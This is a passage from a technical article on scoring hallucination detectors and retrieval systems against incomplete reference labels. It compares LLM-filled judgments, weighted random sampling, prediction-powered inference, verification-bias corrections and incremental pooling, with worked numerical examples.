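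A language model doesn't need to learn relevance from the pool, and since 2024 several groups have tried using one to supply missing judgments. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) randomly removed between 10% and 90% of the relevant judgments from three years of the TREC Deep Learning track, then had a model regrade the affected passages from 0 to 3. The prompt included two examples of each grade. The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of systems with the original judgments and the ranking after 90% of the relevant judgments were removed.

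| Track | Gaps filled by GPT-3.5 | Filled by Vicuña-7B | Counted as non-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.927 | 0.862 | 0.624 |
| 2020 | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| 2021 | 0.923 | 0.871 | 0.508 |

The improvement is large, but the test is easier than it looks. Like the bpref experiment, it removed judgments at random, so it did not imitate a biased pool. Upadhyay and colleagues also removed only judgments of relevant passages, so a model that called every unjudged passage relevant would have been wrong only about the grade. In real collections, most unjudged documents are non-relevant. When assessors went back to TREC-8, only about 4% of the documents they read were relevant, so a model too ready to call documents relevant would have mislabeled many of them.

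Predicted labels can also produce good rankings but inaccurate scores. In a separate check on newer data, the keyword-based system BM25 scored 0.263 with the original judgments, 0.272 when GPT-3.5's labels filled the gaps, and only 0.155 when Vicuña's labels did.

### Leaving a system out and filling its gaps

In *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) used a test much closer to the problem of a novel system. They took 28 runs from a TREC conversational search track. For each run in turn, they removed the judgments that only that run had contributed, had a model label those passages, and checked how far the run moved from its original rank.

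When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) supplied the missing labels, the error in a run's rank grew with the share of its top ten passages that had lost their judgments. ChatGPT's grades were too lenient. On a test set of 917 passages, it labelled as relevant 130 of the 449 that people had judged non-relevant, and it gave the top grade to 222 passages, compared with 23 for people. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggest that the example in the prompt, a perfect answer, may have encouraged this. Runs missing more judgments had more passages graded this leniently, while the other runs kept their stricter human judgments.

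LLaMA-3 showed no such trend and consistently put the missing run near its original rank. The paper attributes this to LLaMA-3's closer agreement with human labels, but that explanation doesn't fit, because only the fine-tuned versions agreed better than ChatGPT, with a kappa of up to 0.73 on the test set. The version that filled the gaps was not fine-tuned, and its kappa was 0.13, compared with 0.54 for ChatGPT. It is unclear why this version worked or whether it would work again.

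Abbasiantaeb and colleagues advise against mixing human and model judgments when many of a new system's results are unjudged. They recommend having the model relabel the whole pool, so that its bias affects every system. When ChatGPT did this, its ranking of the 28 runs had a tau of 0.93 with the human ranking on one common measure and 0.84 on a version limited to the top three results. Agreement on individual passages was poor, with a kappa of 0.27. Relabelling also discards the human judgments, which brings back the danger that a system scores well by sharing the model's mistakes.

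*Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* also removes all of a team's runs at once, as in the stricter leave-out-uniques test, before a model predicts the missing judgments.

*Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) uses a debate between several language-model agents to fill gaps in a benchmark's relevance labels, then rescores 25 retrieval systems. Every system's success rate in the top ten rose, and the system with the most gaps before filling gained the most. The paper takes this as confirmation that gaps had penalised some systems more than others. They very likely had, but the rise is weak evidence for it, because marking more passages as relevant can never turn a success into a failure, and a labeller that accepted far too many passages would also help the system with the most gaps.

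The paper also reports that the last retrievers added exposed hardly any new gaps, and concludes that the bias is "effectively resolved". But this result, like a good result on a leave-out-uniques test, can't reveal passages that all 25 retrievers miss.

### When filling is worse than leaving the gaps

Filling in missing judgments with a poor labeller can harm an evaluation more than leaving them missing. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used human judgments for the top three documents from each system and labels from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the others in the top ten. They then tested which pairs of systems differed significantly and compared the results with those from human judgments throughout. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all the results agree and about 0 when they agree no more than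 by chance.

| Labels for the documents below the top three | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human judgments only) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Model with instructions only | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Model with one relevant example | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Model with a description of relevance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

When the model was given only instructions, its labels made the comparisons less reliable on all three collections. Adding one relevant example from the same topic was enough to make filling in the missing labels worthwhile on the two collections of short passages. On TREC-8, which has much longer documents, no version was as reliable as using the human judgments alone. The best approach there was to have the model describe what made a document relevant, based on the human judgments for that topic, and then use that description to judge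 the rest.

Having people judge the top three documents from each system also worked better than having them judge a sample of the whole pool, for similar effort. Otero and Parapar argue that human judgments near the top also limit the advantage of systems that resemble the labeller. They cite the TREC run built to exploit an automatic judge, which ranked 5th under that judge and 28th under human assessors. But people judged the top three documents from every system in their experiment, so they didn't test what happens to a system added later.

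The nearest equivalent for detectors would be to have people judge each detector's highest-scoring flags and let a model label the others, with examples of confirmed errors in its prompt. Choosing flags this way requires detectors that output scores, but filling in missing labels works in principle for any kind of detector.

### Filling the gaps for A and B

Valjakka and colleagues' study of labelling criteria reports GPT-5.4's error rates as a judge of trivia answers. These rates give a rough idea of what filling might do for B. When prompted to judge factual correctness, GPT-5.4 labelled 15% of correct answers as hallucinated and missed 12% of hallucinated ones. When prompted to reject anything absent from a short reference answer, the rates were 76% and 1%. The table applies these rates to the benchmark's 860 unjudged items and keeps the human judgments on the other 140.

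| Treatment of unjudged items | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Counted as correct text | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Ignored | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Filled, factual prompt | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Filled, reference prompt | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Filling is the only treatment that puts B ahead on F1, and it does so with either prompt. It supplies labels for errors that neither detector flagged, so A's recall is no longer inflated. The scores are far too low, because most of the 860 items are correct and even a 15% error rate mislabels 119 correct items as errors. The benchmark appears to contain 309 errors with the factual prompt and 795 with the other prompt, but it actually contains 200.

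The last row also shows the problem with mixed judgments. A and B have the same true precision, but B appears much better because people had rejected A's false alarms, while the model with the reference prompt labels most of B's false alarms as errors. If the model relabelled all 1,000 items with that prompt, both detectors would have a precision of 0.95, which is wrong by the same amount for each.

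These results assume that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If only 20 of B's 68 unjudged flags were real errors, its true F1 would be 0.53, well below A's 0.63. With the factual prompt and independent mistakes, filling would still rank A first, with an F1 of 0.47 to B's 0.43. But if B were an LLM judge that made the same mistakes as the labeller, the labeller would confirm all 48 of B's unjudged false alarms. Filling would then give B an F1 of 0.61 and wrongly rank it above A.

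## Random sampling and weighted estimates

An evaluator who can collect a few hundred more human judgments can select unjudged items at random, record each one's probability of selection, and give more weight to those that were less likely to be selected. The evaluator then doesn't have to make assumptions about the unjudged items.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let πᵢ be the probability that item i enters the judged sample, and let yᵢ be 1 if the item is an error and 0 if it isn't. The inverse-probability estimator of the number of errors, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

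estimated errors = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the judged items. An error with one chance in four of selection counts as four errors when it comes up and as none when it doesn't, so on average it counts as one. The same is true of every other error, so the average estimate over all possible samples equals the true total.

To score a detector, the evaluator adds up only the items it flagged, which estimates its number of correct flags. Dividing by the number of flags gives precision, and dividing by the estimated total of errors gives recall. (Recall is then a ratio of two estimates, so it has a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows.)

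This reasoning applies to any detector, including one built after the evaluator drew the sample, as long as every item had a known probability of selection above zero. An ordinary pool doesn't meet this condition, because items outside it have no chance of selection and no weight can make up for that.

In the example of detectors A and B, reviewers have already judged 140 of the 1,000 items. Suppose they now judge a random half of B's 68 unjudged flags and a random quarter of the other 792 unjudged items. The table shows what they should find on average.

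| Group | Items | Judged | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already judged | 140 | 140 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| B's unjudged flags | 68 | 34 | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Everything else | 792 | 198 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

B has 72 correct flags among the items already judged and an estimated 48 among the others, so its precision is 120/144, or 0.83. The estimated total is 200 errors, so B's recall is 0.60. A's recall falls from 0.83 to its true value of 0.50. F1 is 0.63 for A and 0.70 for B, which ranks the two detectors correctly.

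An evaluator can use the same judgments to score a later detector, C. Suppose C flags 100 items, including 30 known errors. Among its other flags, the sample includes six errors from the group with weight 2 and two from the group with weight 4. C then has about 30 + 12 + 8 = 50 correct flags, a precision of 0.50. Few of C's flags are in the sample, so this estimate could easily be off by 0.1, but it isn't biased against C. For detectors that give scores, the evaluator can calculate AUROC on the sample by weighting each pair of items by one over the probability that both are sampled.

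Weighting doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes, though. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the errors in the text they read, the estimated total will be about a quarter too low.

### Why recall costs more than precision

If reviewers judge n of the N items in a group and a share p of them are errors, the estimated number of errors in the group has a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 × N × √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

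For B's unjudged flags, this gives 48 ± 7.5 errors and a precision between 0.78 and 0.89. For everything else, it gives 32 ± 19 errors. Combining the two margins puts recall between 0.54 and 0.66. (The formula is crude when reviewers have found only eight errors, and a more careful interval would extend further toward low recall.)

The two intervals are about equally wide, but estimating precision took 34 new judgments and estimating recall took 232. Precision depends only on the items B flagged, most of which are errors. Recall also depends on the errors B didn't flag, and 96% of the unflagged items judged were not errors.

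If reviewers judged 34 of those 792 items instead of 198, each error they found would represent about 23 errors. Estimated recall would be 0.71 if they found no errors, 0.63 if they found one, 0.56 if they found two, and 0.50 if they found three. They would have roughly a one in four chance of finding none.

Ranking A and B takes far fewer judgments than measuring their recall. B has a higher F1 than A if at least 37 of its 68 unjudged flags are real errors. The first 34 judgments give an interval of about 40 to 55 real errors among those flags, which is enough to rank B above A.

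Random sampling requires more judgments as errors become rarer. The relative standard error of an estimated count of rare errors is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found, so getting it down to 20% requires finding about 25 errors. That takes about 620 judgments at an error rate of 4% and about 1,450 at the 1.7% rate in *HalluPeer*, which is more than the benchmark's 1,161 real reviews.

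The benchmark's two experts labeled those reviews without help from any detector, so every model tested on them is a novel detector and the labels favor none of them. The table gives results for three models, including one tested both before and after training on artificial examples.

| Model | Found, of 20 hallucinations | False alarms, of 1,141 other reviews | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
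| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 | 252 | 7% |

The false-alarm rates are fairly precise. The trained Qwen model's rate is 22%, with an interval from 20% to 24%. Claude's recall is less precise. It found 17 of the 20 hallucinations, or 85%, with an interval from about 64% to 95%. Some models found all 20, but the difference of three could easily be due to chance.

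The experts may also have missed some hallucinations. If only 5% of the trained Qwen model's 252 apparent false alarms were real hallucinations, they would have missed 13, and the true total would be 33 instead of 20. A separate check is somewhat reassuring. Experts inspected 200 of the model's flags on a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11, or 5.5%. At that rate, its 272 flagged reviews would contain about 15 hallucinations, and the reference already records 20. The check is only a rough guide because it counted flags instead of reviews and took 200 consecutive flags instead of a random sample, which would have supported an estimate for the whole set.

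### Unequal chances in retrieval

An evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of judgments by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Retrieval researchers developed this method for search results. *A Statistical Method for System Evaluation Using Incomplete Judgments* (Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz, 2006) illustrates it with a list of 1,000 documents, 250 of them relevant. If every document is equally likely to be drawn, estimating the relevant share to within 0.03 takes about 833 draws.

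Now suppose documents in the top half of the list are three times as likely to be drawn as those in the bottom half. The estimate stays unbiased if each relevant document from the top half counts as 2/3 and each one from the bottom half counts as 2. Reaching the same accuracy takes 463 draws if all 250 relevant documents are in the top half, and 1,944 if they are all in the bottom half. A bad guess about where the relevant documents are therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

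Average precision is harder to estimate because the credit for a relevant document depends on the documents above it. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005), in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, rewrite it as a sum over pairs of ranks:

AP = (1/R) × Σ rel(i) × rel(j) / i, for all j ≤ i

where R is the number of relevant documents and rel(i) is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant. They draw one sample of documents for all the systems, favouring those that rank high in many lists. Each pair of sampled documents then gets a weight equal to its importance for a given system divided by its chance of selection. They also estimate R from the sample.

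They compared this method on TREC-8 with a shallower pool that required the same number of judgments. The full pool averaged 1,737 judgments per topic. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the systems' estimated MAP and their MAP with the full pool.

| Judgments per topic | Error, shallow pool | Error, sample | Tau, shallow pool | Tau, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.072 | 0.020 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
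| 95 | 0.066 | 0.012 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 260 | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the 2006 study, Aslam and colleagues also tested unseen systems by drawing the sample from two thirds of the runs and using it to score the remaining third. With 40 judgments per topic, the error was 0.020 for the runs left out and 0.029 for those that had contributed, so leaving runs out did not visibly increase their error.

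Inferred average precision is a simpler method that gives every document in the pool the same chance. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, start from the idea that average precision is the expected result of a small experiment: pick a relevant document at random, pick a random rank at or above it, and see whether the document there is relevant. For a relevant document at rank k, the estimated precision is

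1/k + (d/k) × r/(r + n)

where d is the number of pooled documents above rank k, and r and n are the numbers of those that assessors have judged relevant and non-relevant. Inferred AP is the average of these values over the known relevant documents, with zero for any the system didn't retrieve.

The seven documents in the list that illustrated bpref were, in order, relevant, unjudged, non-relevant, relevant, unjudged, unjudged and relevant. If the whole list is in the pool, the estimated precisions at the three relevant documents are 1, 0.625 and 0.714. If a fourth relevant document was never retrieved, inferred AP is 0.58 and ordinary average precision is 0.48.

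With a random 10% of the TREC-8 judgments, inferred AP had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.148 for bpref. This comparison favors inferred AP because bpref is not an estimate of average precision. The two measures ranked the systems about equally well, with a tau of 0.885 for inferred AP and 0.876 for bpref.

All of these experiments treated the full pool's scores as correct, so they show that a sample can reproduce those scores, but not that the pool was fair. On AQUAINT, a sample from a pool without the Sabir run could not have included the relevant documents that only that run contributed. Buckley and colleagues warn that any method that selects documents from the early ranks of existing systems may limit how useful the collection is for evaluating later systems.

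This problem is easier to avoid with a hallucination benchmark than with a web collection. When a benchmark has only a few thousand items, the evaluator can give even the least suspicious ones a reasonable chance of selection.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. The definitive test may be a biopsy, which is expensive and unpleasant, so doctors order it mostly for patients whose screening result was positive. Calculating accuracy from the biopsied patients alone then gives a distorted answer, an error known as verification bias.

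Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 160 test positive. Doctors verify 120 of these and find the disease in 90. They verify only 84 of the 840 who test negative and find it in 4. Among verified patients, the test caught 90 of 94 cases, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) seems to be 96%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, seems to be 73% (80 of 110).

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the disease rate among verified patients to everyone with the same screening result:

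sensitivity = P(+) × P(disease | +) / [P(+) × P(disease | +) + P(−) × P(disease | −)]

Three quarters of the verified positives had the disease, which implies 120 cases among all 160 positives. One in 21 of the verified negatives had it, which implies 40 cases among all 840 negatives. The test therefore detected an estimated 120 of 160 total cases, for a corrected sensitivity of 75%, and the corrected specificity is 95%. Counting each verified positive as 4/3 people and each verified negative as ten gives the same result.

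The correction assumes that, among people with the same screening result, the decision to verify did not depend on whether they were ill. This assumption often fails, for example when a doctor orders a biopsy despite a negative result because the patient has worrying symptoms. Patients who are verified after a negative result are then more likely to be ill than those who are not, and the correction makes the screening test look worse than it is. If the symptoms are on record, researchers can apply the correction separately to patients with and without them.

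Reviewers can bias a detector's evaluation if they check the unflagged items that look suspicious and treat them as typical of all unflagged items. In Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset, adjudicators saw almost none of the sections that both the annotators and the judge had passed, so there is almost no data for correcting estimates for that group. Random sampling avoids this bias because the choice of items to review doesn't depend on how suspicious they look.

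### Adding labels from a judge

An LLM judge can label every item in a benchmark, while people can label only some. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's labels for the whole set and a random human-labelled sample to correct them:

estimated error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate in the sample)

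The original method sets λ to 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's bias appears in both of its rates and cancels on average. λ affects only the width of the interval.

Of the 792 items that neither B nor the pool picked out, 32 are errors. If the judge again had GPT-5.4's error rates with the factual prompt, it would mislabel 15.2% of the correct items and miss 11.7% of the errors, so it would mark about 144 items as errors. In the sample of 198, a quarter of the items, it would mark 36 and people would mark 8. With λ at 1, the estimate is 144 − 4 × (36 − 8) = 32, which matches the true number of errors.

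However, the margin is now ±35, compared with ±19 from the human labels alone. About 116 of the judge's 144 error labels are wrong, and chance variation in how many of these wrong labels enter the sample adds more noise than the judge removes. The best value of λ here is about 0.19, which gives ±17. So a judge that is right about 85% of the time saves very little work when errors are rare. Its false-alarm rate matters most. A judge with Claude Opus 4.7's results on *HalluPeer* would reduce the margin to about ±9.

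The sensitivity-specificity correction, also called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, works backwards from the judge's error rates. If the judge marks a share p of the items as errors,

estimated error rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 792 items, this is (0.182 + 0.848 − 1)/(0.883 + 0.848 − 1), or 4%, which again means 32 errors. But the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels. Overestimating the judge's false-alarm rate by two percentage points would lower the answer to 11 errors, and underestimating it by two points would raise the answer to 52.

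Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested this correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used human votes on a tenth of the comparisons to correct GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on the rest. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots tested. The correction largely removed the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

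Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on errors and correct items, their formula requires an accuracy of at least 85% when half the items are errors, and about 97% when only 4% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

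In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. With a well-chosen λ, no other standard method does better on yes-or-no labels. They also used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to judge contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with human votes on a random 10%. The 90% intervals from prediction-powered inference had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with a tuned λ and 0.35 to 0.44 with λ at 1, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the sensitivity-specificity correction.

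An interval 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1 is useless. Even the best intervals are less impressive than they look, because each used 41 to 49 human votes, which alone give a width of at most 0.26 by the usual formula. These judges were weak and seem to have added nothing to what the human votes provided.

Lee and colleagues show one advantage of the sensitivity-specificity correction: the human-labelled set doesn't need to have the same share of errors as the benchmark. An evaluator could measure the judge's error rates on a set with plenty of known errors and reuse them on other data, provided the rates are the same there. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a random sample of the items being evaluated. In its usual form, it also requires a sampling plan that doesn't change as labels come in, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*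 (2026) cites extensions that relax this requirement.

### When the judge's error rate differs between detectors

Reusing a judge's benchmark-wide error rates to compare detectors is risky, because the judge's error rates can differ from one detector's flags to another's. Suppose two detectors each flag 100 items, 80 of them correctly, and a judge checks the flags. Across the benchmark, the judge catches 88% of errors and wrongly labels 15% of correct items as errors. One detector is an LLM that makes many of the same mistakes as the judge, so the judge confirms 76 of its 80 correct flags and 12 of its 20 false alarms. The other detector compares text with sources, and the judge confirms 60 of its correct flags and 3 of its false alarms.

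The LLM and the source checker both have a true precision of 0.80, but the judge's raw verdicts give estimates of 0.88 and 0.63, respectively. Correcting both estimates with the benchmark-wide rates gives (0.88 − 0.15)/0.73 = 1.00 and (0.63 − 0.15)/0.73 = 0.66. The correction widens the false gap from 0.25 to 0.34 because it divides every difference by 0.73.

Some of this is hard to avoid even if the detector and the judge are unrelated. A detector's false alarms are correct items that it labeled as wrong, so a judge is probably more likely to mislabel them than ordinary correct items.

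*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from an exam with known answers. Gemma's true lead was 0.048. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
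| Sensitivity-specificity correction, shared rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Same correction, separate rates for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong estimate much worse, yet its interval still excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference did get the direction right, but it overstated the lead threefold.

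Fiedler recommends computing the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately on each system's output before correcting anything. This value is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. In the biology test it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, a large enough gap to warn against using a shared correction. Similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction will work, though. In mathematics, the gap was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

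People need to label a separate random sample of each detector's flags. Every added detector increases the amount of labeling, although a flag shared by several detectors needs only one label. The automated judge's labels can then narrow the interval around each human estimate, but they can't determine which detector is better.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors are missing from the reference judgments with less work. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. If two reviewers independently find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total number of errors is n₁ × n₂ / m.

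In the running example, A found 100 real errors and the annotators found 40, with 20 in common, so the annotators caught 20% of A's errors. If they also caught 20% of all errors, the total is 40/0.2, or 200, which matches the true total. This estimate required no new judgments, but with an overlap of only 20 it could easily be off by 50.

This estimate works here because the annotators were just as likely to find an error that A had found as one that A had missed. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 100 errors are obvious and 100 are subtle, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 90 errors, and about 65 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 90 × 90/65, or 125. Together the reviewers have found 115, so the estimate implies that about ten errors are missing, when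 85 are.

The estimate is too low when the errors that one reviewer finds easily are also easy for the other, as would happen with two LLM judges that accept the same plausible falsehoods. It also leaves out any errors that neither reviewer could ever find. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers tend to find different errors. Suppose there are 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. If one reviewer finds 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and the other does the reverse, they share only about 16 finds, and the estimate is 506 errors instead of 200.

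Pairing reviewers who work differently, such as a person and a source-checking program, makes them less likely to miss the same errors, but the counts can't show whether they still do. The estimate also requires each reviewer's separate findings. *HalluPeer* reports only a joint total of 20 for its two experts, so readers can't make even this rough estimate of what the experts missed.

Carefully reviewing a random sample of the items that no reviewer or detector flagged is a more direct test of the capture-recapture estimate. In the example with 85 missing errors, if the benchmark had 1,000 items and there were no false alarms, 885 items would be unflagged. A review of 100 of them should find nine or ten errors, compared with about one if the capture-recapture estimate were correct.

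## Judging the new findings of each added detector

Random sampling spreads the reviewers' time over the whole benchmark. If the aim is only to compare a new detector with older ones, reviewers can concentrate on the flags it raised that nobody has judged:

1. Run the new detector on every item and save its output.
2. Set aside its flags on items that already have a verdict.
3. Have adjudicators judge all the remaining flags.
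4. Add their verdicts to the reference and give it a new version number.
5. Rescore every detector, old and new, against that version.

In the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, 48 of detector B's 68 unjudged flags were real errors. Adding these to the 120 errors already labelled gives 168 of the benchmark's 200 errors.

| Reference | Recall of A | F1 of A | Precision of B | Recall of B | F1 of B |
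|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (120 errors) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Version 2 (168 errors) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| All 200 errors | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A's precision is 0.83 throughout. After 68 judgments, the two detectors are ranked correctly. One expert verdict on each flag would cost about $590, assuming four minutes per item, the time Seo and colleagues' readers took, and $130 an hour, the rate Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners.

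Step 2 can hide a problem when items are long, because an adjudicator may have cleared a whole section after considering one objection, while the new detector may flag it for a different reason. Such flags are worth rechecking, but reopening only the verdicts that went against the new detector would bias the reference in its favour.

### Scores from different versions

A's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.69 even though its output never changed. Anyone who compared A's published score on version 1 with B's score on version 2 would conclude that A was better. Each score should therefore be reported with the version of the reference used to compute it. Rescoring an old detector requires its saved flags, because a company may have withdrawn or updated the model behind it.

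Newly found relevant documents can also lower scores in retrieval. When Voorhees and colleagues added 158 of them to the TREC-8 judgments, the best run's mean average precision (MAP) fell from 0.469 to 0.459, although the run was unchanged since 1999. The ranking of runs barely moved because the other runs' scores fell too.

Results were less stable for TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research built in several rounds in 2020. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees rescored the first round's runs after the second round raised the number of judgments from about 8,500 to about 20,000. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.95, but one run moved 33 places when ranked by precision in the top five results.

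Developers can also tune a system on an earlier version of the reference. To prevent this from inflating scores, TREC-COVID removed all previously judged documents for a topic before scoring each new round. This made scores less stable, since each round relied only on its own judgments. A hallucination benchmark could add fresh responses with each version as a similar safeguard.

### A retrieval pool that grew from five systems to 62

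In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on 11 search systems built from five embedding models (which turn text into vectors) and keyword search. For each query, GPT-4.1, the only judge, graded every document that any system placed in its top 100.

To measure the harm from not judging a newcomer's documents, the experiment left out one model family at a time and treated as non-relevant any document that only that family had found. The scores are for nDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing highly graded documents near the top of its first ten results.

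| Dataset | Pairs of systems ranked in the wrong order | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

Judging each newcomer's documents removed all 19 ranking errors. This result follows from the study's design, because Nelson and colleagues treated the ranking from the full set of GPT-4.1 judgments as correct, and judging the missing documents restores that set exactly. The study is more useful for showing how much the harm from missing judgments varies. Natural Questions had no ranking errors, which they link to greater overlap between the families' results.

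GPT-4.1's ranking can be checked against the ranking from human labels. The Spearman correlation between them, where 1 means the same order, was 0.91 to 0.95 on three datasets and 0.69 on TREC-COVID. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the specialised subject. But TREC-COVID also has by far the fullest human judgments, with about 1,327 relevant documents per query compared with one to three on the others, so the higher correlations come from datasets with very sparse human judgments. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the whole TREC-COVID pool, it disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 27% of the documents, though the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.89.

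For a news question-answering system, Nelson and colleagues started with five search configurations and reached 62 in four weeks. The final pool had 766,350 judgments, 4.9 times fewer than the 3,765,643 needed to judge each configuration separately. Judging them all with GPT-4.1 cost about $800. The same money would buy about 90 expert verdicts at the rates above, so a hallucination reference that relies on experts can grow this way only if each new detector adds few unjudged flags.

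They also added the 11 systems in 500 random orders to see whether rankings changed as the pool grew. On two datasets no pair ever swapped. On the other two, the only swaps were between systems whose final scores differed by less than 0.001. A new judgment can't change the precision of a system whose results already have verdicts, and for any one query it changes every such system's recall by the same factor. (An average over queries has no such guarantee, because the factor differs from query to query.)

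### Does the newcomer gain on recall?

Judging only B's flags inflates B's recall, because it adds errors B found and none that it missed. B's recall is 0.71 on version 2 and should be 0.60. A had the same advantage when reviewers judged its flags for version 1. On version 2, both recalls are too high by the same factor, 200/168, so B's recall is still 1.2 times A's, which is the correct ratio.

This works only if reviewers have judged all the flags of every detector in the comparison. In Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset, reviewers have not judged the new flags from either the nine new GPT-5 runs or the nine Gemini runs. If they judged only Gemini's, its valid new findings would count as correct while GPT-5's would still count as false alarms.

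F1 can rank detectors in the wrong order even when reviewers have judged every flag. Suppose one detector raises 50 flags, all correct, and another raises 160, of which 80 are correct. Together they find 100 of the 200 real errors. The first detector has the higher F1 (0.67 to 0.62) when recall is calculated from those 100 errors, but the second does (0.44 to 0.40) when it is calculated from all 200. Leaving out the errors that neither detector found inflates recall, so F1 gives too little weight to the second detector's additional correct flags.

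Recall depends on the total number of errors, which can be estimated by checking a random sample of unflagged items. Without that sample, reporting precision and the number of confirmed errors is safer than reporting recall or F1 as if the reference were complete. Detector A found 100 confirmed errors and detector B found 120, and neither count depends on how many errors remain undiscovered.

### Choosing what to judge when money is short

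Several detectors added at once may produce more flags than reviewers can read. *Efficient Construction of Large Test Collections* (Cormack, Palmer and Clarke, 1998) proposed two ways to find relevant documents with less effort.

One method is move-to-front pooling, which starts every system with the same priority. The assessor judges the highest-ranked unjudged document from a system with top priority. If the document is relevant, the system gets the maximum priority; otherwise its priority drops. Assessors therefore spend most of their time on systems that are currently returning relevant documents. Buckley and colleagues calculated that, for the same number of judgments as a pool of depth 50, this method would recover 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while assessors read only 48% of the non-relevant ones. They expected it to double the pool depth possible on a given budget,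 which would still be too shallow for very large collections.

Finding more relevant documents doesn't necessarily make a comparison fairer. In 2017, TREC built a collection of 1.8 million news articles with a related method that also favours the runs with the best record so far. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) reports that a large share of the known relevant documents were each retrieved by only one team, and that the collection was less reusable than hoped. With a small budget, this kind of selection could be unfair even to systems that contributed. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 in its top 100, and a third of the relevant documents in the selection came from that run alone.

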